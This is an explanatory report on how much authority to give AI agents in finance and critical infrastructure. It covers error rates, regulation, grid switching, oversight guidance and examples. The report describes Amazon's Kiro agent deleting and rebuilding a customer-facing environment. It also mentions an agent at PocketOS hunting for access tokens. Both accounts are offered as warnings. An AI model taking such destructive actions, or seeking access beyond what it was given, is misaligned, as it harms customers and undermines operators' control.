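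In the European Union, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms since January 2025 to test their computer systems, report serious failures and manage the risks from technology suppliers. The act applies to AI agents as it does to other software, and the EU's AI Act imposes separate duties. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that explicitly cover agents. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much harm each could do and set controls accordingly.

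All of these leave the acceptable error rate to the firm. A bank has to work out from its own losses whether one wrong payment in 10,000 is good enough.

### How far financial firms have gone

Most published accounts describe small steps. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, firms reported that 55 percent of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 percent were fully autonomous. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) describes British banks as ahead of their European rivals in trying out agents for customers. It also cites predictions by the research firm Gartner that 40 percent of financial firms would use agents by the end of 2026, and that companies in all industries would abandon more than 40 percent of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear value.

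The pace has picked up since that survey. The FCA's *Mills Review* found firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. There are still few outside agents. RUSI reports that agents account for 2.5 percent of searches at the department store John Lewis, up from 0.3 percent a year earlier. None of these figures show how much money an agent may commit without approval, which a company would most like to know before setting its own limit.

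### When many firms use the same model

The survey also found that three suppliers accounted for 44 percent of the model providers that firms named. Companies that use the same model may make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose a false report of a bank failure appears online, and agents at 20 firms each sell $50 million of shares because of it. Each firm stays within its own limit, but together they sell $1 billion of shares within seconds. Other agents may then take the falling price as confirmation of the report.

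The evidence that firms share suppliers is better than the evidence that their agents would behave alike. Different models often give the same wrong answers to exam questions, but firms give their agents different instructions, data and limits, which should make their trades less similar. Banking regulators were nonetheless stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks in October 2026, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). Britain has also designated its first critical third parties, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Payments View* (2026). These are suppliers whose failure could disrupt much of the financial system, and designation lets regulators supervise them directly.

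### Insuring an agent's mistakes

Shared models are a problem for insurers too. Insurance works by pooling losses that rarely happen together. An insurer that covers 3,000 companies using the same payments agent could receive thousands of claims in one week if fraudsters find a way to fool the agent.

Insurers also lack the records they need to set a price. Suppose an agent makes 100 payments a year of $2 million each and gets one in 10,000 wrong. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, and an insurer might charge somewhat more than that. But if the insurer knows only that the agent has made 300 payments without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 1 percent, which would make the expected loss $2 million a year. The insurer can charge for the worst case, cap what it will pay or refuse the business.

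Some insurers have refused to cover AI risks. Since January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps in cover. A company's fraud insurance may not help either. If it covers payments an employee is tricked into making, the insurer may object that an AI agent is not an employee, much as a British bank might object that software is not a consumer.

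### Automation that already moves large sums

Software has moved large sums for decades without anyone approving each transaction. Knight's SMARS system alone handled at least 1 percent of all trading in listed US shares, and banks settle large transfers automatically every working day. Defenders of delegation can fairly argue that the amount of money is not in itself a reason to require human approval. Knight could not have carried on its normal business if a person had to approve each order.

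But these older systems have a much narrower job than an AI agent. A settlement system transfers an amount that someone else has decided to an account that someone else has chosen. Engineers can list the inputs it accepts and test how it handles them. An agent that pays invoices reads text written by strangers, some of whom want to steal from the company, and decides what to do next. A fixed program can also fail badly, as Knight's did, but it doesn't look for ways around an obstacle. An agent may, as the one at PocketOS did when it went looking for access tokens.

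An agent's flexibility would have been useful at Knight for monitoring rather than trading. In the hour and a half before trading began, staff ignored 97 emails that identified the fault. An agent could have read them all, noticed that they mentioned a function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier, and called an engineer. Later it could have flagged that 212 orders had produced millions. Neither task requires permission to trade. A firm can let an agent monitor and recommend, while a fixed program with limits the agent can't change sends the money and orders.

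## Critical infrastructure

Power grids have relied on simple automation for decades. When lightning causes a short circuit on a line, a protective relay disconnects the line within about a tenth of a second, long before an operator could react. Engineers trust relays because they can test the fixed rule each one follows. Utilities now have to decide whether AI should make less routine decisions, such as which lines to switch when the grid is congested. A switching mistake can cut off power to thousands of people who had no say in whether the utility used AI.

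### How a switching error spreads

Suppose a city uses 900 megawatts of power and gets it over three lines, each carrying 300 megawatts and able to carry 400 safely. A faulty meter reads 700 megawatts for the whole city. An AI system calculates that two lines could carry 350 each, and disconnects the third to relieve congestion elsewhere. The two remaining lines now carry 450 each, which is 50 above their safe limit.

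An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags. It may last ten minutes before it touches a tree or its relay disconnects it. The last remaining line then has to carry 900 megawatts, more than twice its limit, and it disconnects within seconds.

To detect the error in time, the operator needs information from a source other than the faulty meter. A simulation that used the same meter would have approved the plan, but meters on the two lines would show the overload immediately. The operator can then contain the error by reconnecting the third line. If its breaker sticks, the operator can disconnect customers who use a total of 100 megawatts, which brings both lines back to 400 megawatts each. Once a second line has failed, 500 megawatts must be disconnected within seconds, which only automatic equipment can do.

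The table gives the cost of each outcome, assuming each megawatt-hour the city doesn't receive costs its residents and businesses $10,000. The last column applies the break-even formula to a switching decision that saves $2,000 when it is correct.

| How the error ends | Power lost | Cost (dollars) | Tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator closes the third line within minutes | None | 0 | No limit |
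| The operator disconnects some customers in time | 100 megawatts for 30 minutes | 500,000 | 1 in 251 |
| A second line fails and automatic equipment disconnects customers | 500 megawatts for 2 hours | 10 million | 1 in 5,001 |
| All three lines fail | 900 megawatts for 8 hours | 72 million | 1 in 36,001 |

The AI system makes the same mistake in every row, and only the containment differs.

A large grid can collapse faster than any operator can respond. On April 28, 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power about half a minute after large generators began disconnecting in quick succession. Excessive voltage, not AI, triggered the collapse. Operators took more than 15 hours to restore Spain's transmission network, finishing at about 4 a.m. the next day.

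Restoring power after a total blackout is slow because most power plants need electricity from the grid to start. Operators begin with the few plants that can start alone, often hydroelectric ones, and use them to power a line to the next plant. They reconnect customers in small blocks, since supply has to match demand at every step. Each block draws more power than usual at first, because all its heaters and refrigerators start together. A mistake can black out the restored area and force operators to begin again. Meanwhile, the backup batteries in substations and phone masts run down, so an AI system in a distant data centre may be out of reach when operators want its help.

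### Carnegie's warning about reversing course

AI and infrastructure increasingly depend on each other. In their December 2026 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton and colleagues describe AI as becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI in turn needs electricity, water and telecommunications. A power cut could therefore disable some of the tools operators would use to restore power.

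The study compares this with the 1990s, when utilities gradually connected their systems to the internet. They have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The study also warns that people may lose the chance to step in or reverse course, which could happen in two ways. An operator may have too little time to stop a particular action, or a utility may be unable to stop using AI at all. For example, a water company that closes its manual control room and lets half its operators go can't return to its old way of working within a month, even if every action the AI system takes is reversible.

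Pendleton and colleagues want governments, companies and other organisations to apply to AI the practices that already make other technology in critical systems resilient. They want this done now, while the boom in AI investment can cover the cost and before changes become too expensive. In *From Code to Concrete*, Bob Kolasky, one of those colleagues, more specifically calls for stress tests of the infrastructure that AI runs on, so that a failure in one component doesn't bring down the rest.

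The comparison with the internet is a good reason to plan, before adopting AI, how to return to operating without it. The comparison helps less in deciding which uses to avoid, because utilities also gained a great deal from going online.

### Guidance on AI in operational technology

Operational technology is the equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, such as the computers that run pumps, valves and circuit breakers. In December 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries issued voluntary joint advice on using AI in this equipment, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was one of its two lead authors.

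On physical safety, the agencies say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because it may not be reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information. They do not rule out all AI near machinery, and note that some modern controllers already run small predictive models that spot faults, balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. They see language models mostly in the business offices, working on data exported from the utility's control systems.

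The agencies also advise operators to limit how far AI controls equipment without a person involved, since a problem can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI does change the controls, operators should design the system so that a person steps in when, for example, a reading crosses a safety threshold or a second sensor gives a conflicting reading. In the switching example, the meters on the two remaining lines could provide that second reading.

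Every process that AI runs should have a way back to conventional automation or manual control. CISA and its partners recommend setting thresholds in advance for switching back, and adding AI failures to existing emergency plans, along with ways to bypass or replace the system. Staff need to keep practising manual operation, or they will lose the skill. They should learn to check the AI's output against voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses.

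For an AI system that only gives advice, the agencies prefer that the control network send data out and that the AI have no permanent connection back in. Such a system can't open a breaker, whatever it recommends, and an attacker who takes it over can't use it to reach one.

False alarms can also make a useful system harder to use. The agencies tell operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose 10 of a utility's 1,000 generators will fail in the next month, and an AI system flags 9 of them but also flags 5 percent of the healthy ones. That makes about 50 false alarms, so only about 15 percent of the system's warnings are real, and maintenance crews may soon ignore them.

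A fallback also has to work when nobody expects to need it. Robert Lee runs Dragos, which sells security monitoring for industrial systems, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Lee (2026) asks whether operators could continue manually or with older systems if their AI supplier disappeared overnight. He also points to a December 2025 cyberattack on systems that manage renewable energy in Poland. Companies are now using AI to optimise similar systems, and an attacker could feed that AI false readings.

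An AI system's actions can continue after the system is stopped. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task* (2026) makes this point about Charlotte Water, a North Carolina utility that drew up an AI framework with its employees. If an agent schedules ten pump changes for the night and somebody switches it off after the third, the pump controllers may still carry out the other seven. The stop command has to cancel those seven or hand them to a person who knows which ones the water supply needs.

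### How Google's cooling moved from advice to control

Google handed part of the cooling in its data centres to AI in two stages. In 2016 it introduced a system that recommended energy-saving settings, which operators checked and applied. The operators learned from it, for example that spreading the cooling over more machines helped. But they found that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the same savings without the manual work.

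By August 2018 the AI was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
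3. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence, and any that break safety limits set by the operators.
4. It chooses the remaining action that should use the least energy and sends it to the data centre.
5. The data centre's own control system checks the action against a separate set of limits and carries it out.

Operators' commands override the AI's, and operators can turn off AI control at any time. The cooling then returns smoothly to the fixed rules that the industry normally uses. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Google also restricted the AI to a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

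When the AI took direct control, the energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12 percent below its earlier level. Nine months later, it was about 30 percent below that level. These figures cover only cooling, not the data centre's total electricity use. Google compared the results with its own past performance, so other improvements may have contributed. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the AI broke a limit or an operator took over, which another company would need to know before copying the system.

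Cooling a building is a good task to delegate to an AI system because the building warms up over minutes, which gives operators time to notice a bad setting and reverse it. The system also makes a decision every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. If those decisions were independent and none were wrong, the rule of three would put the error rate below one in 35,000 with 95% confidence. Decisions five minutes apart are not fully independent, because they share the same weather and equipment, but the record still grows far faster than it would for emergency switching on a power grid.

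### Who makes the final decision

Several infrastructure operators now use AI, and they differ in how much authority they give it.

| Operator | What the AI does | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|
| California's grid operator | Goes through requests to take equipment out of service | Human reviewers |
| Swissgrid, Switzerland | Selects and activates control energy | The software, while operators keep an overview |
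| One NZ, New Zealand telecoms | Analyses demand and capacity in the network | People |
| Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, California | Searches technical documents for staff | Plant staff, since the tool doesn't control the plant |
| Google data-centre cooling, as of 2018 | Adjusts the cooling every five minutes | The AI, within limits set by operators who can take over |

Swissgrid and Google both let AI act without approval where it makes frequent adjustments that later ones can usually correct. In the other cases in the table, people make the decisions, and the nuclear plant keeps its AI furthest from the equipment.

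Lee reports that early adopters are moving AI into the control of physical processes, and some are exploring agents for mining and for battery, solar and wind farms. Boards and investors are pressing for adoption, which leaves less time for testing. Lee names no operators, so his account doesn't show how many of these agents can act without approval.

### The AWS disruption of December 2025

Many utilities and companies depend on cloud computing, so a cloud failure can spread to them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, had a 15-hour outage in October 2025 that took many apps and websites offline. A much smaller disruption that December attracted attention because it involved Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent.

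The Financial Times based its account of the AWS incident on four unnamed people. One of them, quoted in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, said engineers let the AI agent resolve an issue "without intervention". The agent chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on (The Decoder, *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*), and a 13-hour interruption followed. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the person using them. According to the newspaper's text in *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the engineers also didn't need the second person's approval that is normally required.

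Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon argues that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, and told reporters it was "a coincidence that AI tools were involved". It describes the event as extremely limited. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it.

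The newspaper also reported a second incident involving AI tools. Amazon first replied that the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". Both replies could be true if the second incident happened outside AWS.

The two sides disagree mainly about what to call the cause of the December interruption. Amazon's public statement doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. The misconfigured permissions explain why the agent could delete it, but not why it chose deletion as a repair. An engineer with the same permissions could have made the same choice, though most would probably hesitate to delete a system that customers were using. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems, which would help whichever account is right.

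### What the EU AI Act requires

Guidance and company policy leave these choices to the operator, but the European Union's AI Act will make some of them compulsory. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if their developers intend them as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

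The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, excludes from this category systems that serve only to improve performance, efficiency or convenience in ways unrelated to safety. But it counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and this rule takes precedence over the exclusion. Software that switches power lines to reduce congestion could fall under either rule, because its purpose is efficiency but a wrong decision could cut power to a hospital. A developer who sells such software as only an optimisation tool therefore can't be sure of avoiding the high-risk duties.

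Three of those duties bear directly on delegation, and the 2026 amendments left them unchanged.

| Duty | What the act requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The developer achieves an appropriate level, keeps it consistent over the system's life and states it in the instructions |
| Robustness | The system withstands errors and faults as far as possible, for example through backups or fail-safe plans |
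| Human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and bring it to a halt in a safe state |

Utilities that use a high-risk system must also assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the act, these overseers should be aware of automation bias. But the act sets no error rate, unlike the safety integrity levels that engineers use for shutdown systems, and it doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. A utility could therefore follow the oversight rules and still have a reviewer who misses most mistakes.

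These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for infrastructure systems of this kind, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Systems already in use by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This exemption matters more for infrastructure than for most industries because utilities often keep control equipment for decades.

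### The cost of refusing automation

Keeping a person in charge can also lead to deaths. On August 14, 2003, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, failed, and the operators didn't notice for more than an hour. Three major lines sagged into trees and disconnected. When a fourth failed shortly after four in the afternoon, the blackout spread across eight US states and Ontario within about seven minutes and cut off some 50 million people. The US-Canadian task force that investigated concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line failed could have prevented the wider collapse. That is about a fortieth of the power the region eventually lost. The researchers Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that the blackout caused about 90 additional deaths in New York City alone.

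Automatic equipment that disconnected some customers when voltage fell too low might have kept the power on for most of the others. In the example of the three lines, automatically disconnecting 500 megawatts after the second line fails limits the cost to 10 million dollars, while waiting for an operator's approval raises it to 72 million.

A fast system can therefore be the better choice even if it makes more mistakes than a person. Suppose a wrong or late action causes the 72-million-dollar blackout. Software that acts in time but chooses wrongly in 5 percent of emergencies would cost an average of 3.6 million dollars per emergency, compared with about 22 million for an operator who chooses wrongly in only 1 percent but acts too late in 30 percent.

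But the 2003 blackout also shows the risk of relying on software. The operators might have acted in time if their alarms had worked, or if they had noticed sooner that the alarms had failed. The automation that could have helped was a fixed rule that engineers could test in advance, not a system that assesses each situation and chooses a response. A utility can use AI to help choose which districts such a rule should disconnect first, and can do so weeks ahead, when engineers have time to check the list and residents have time to object.
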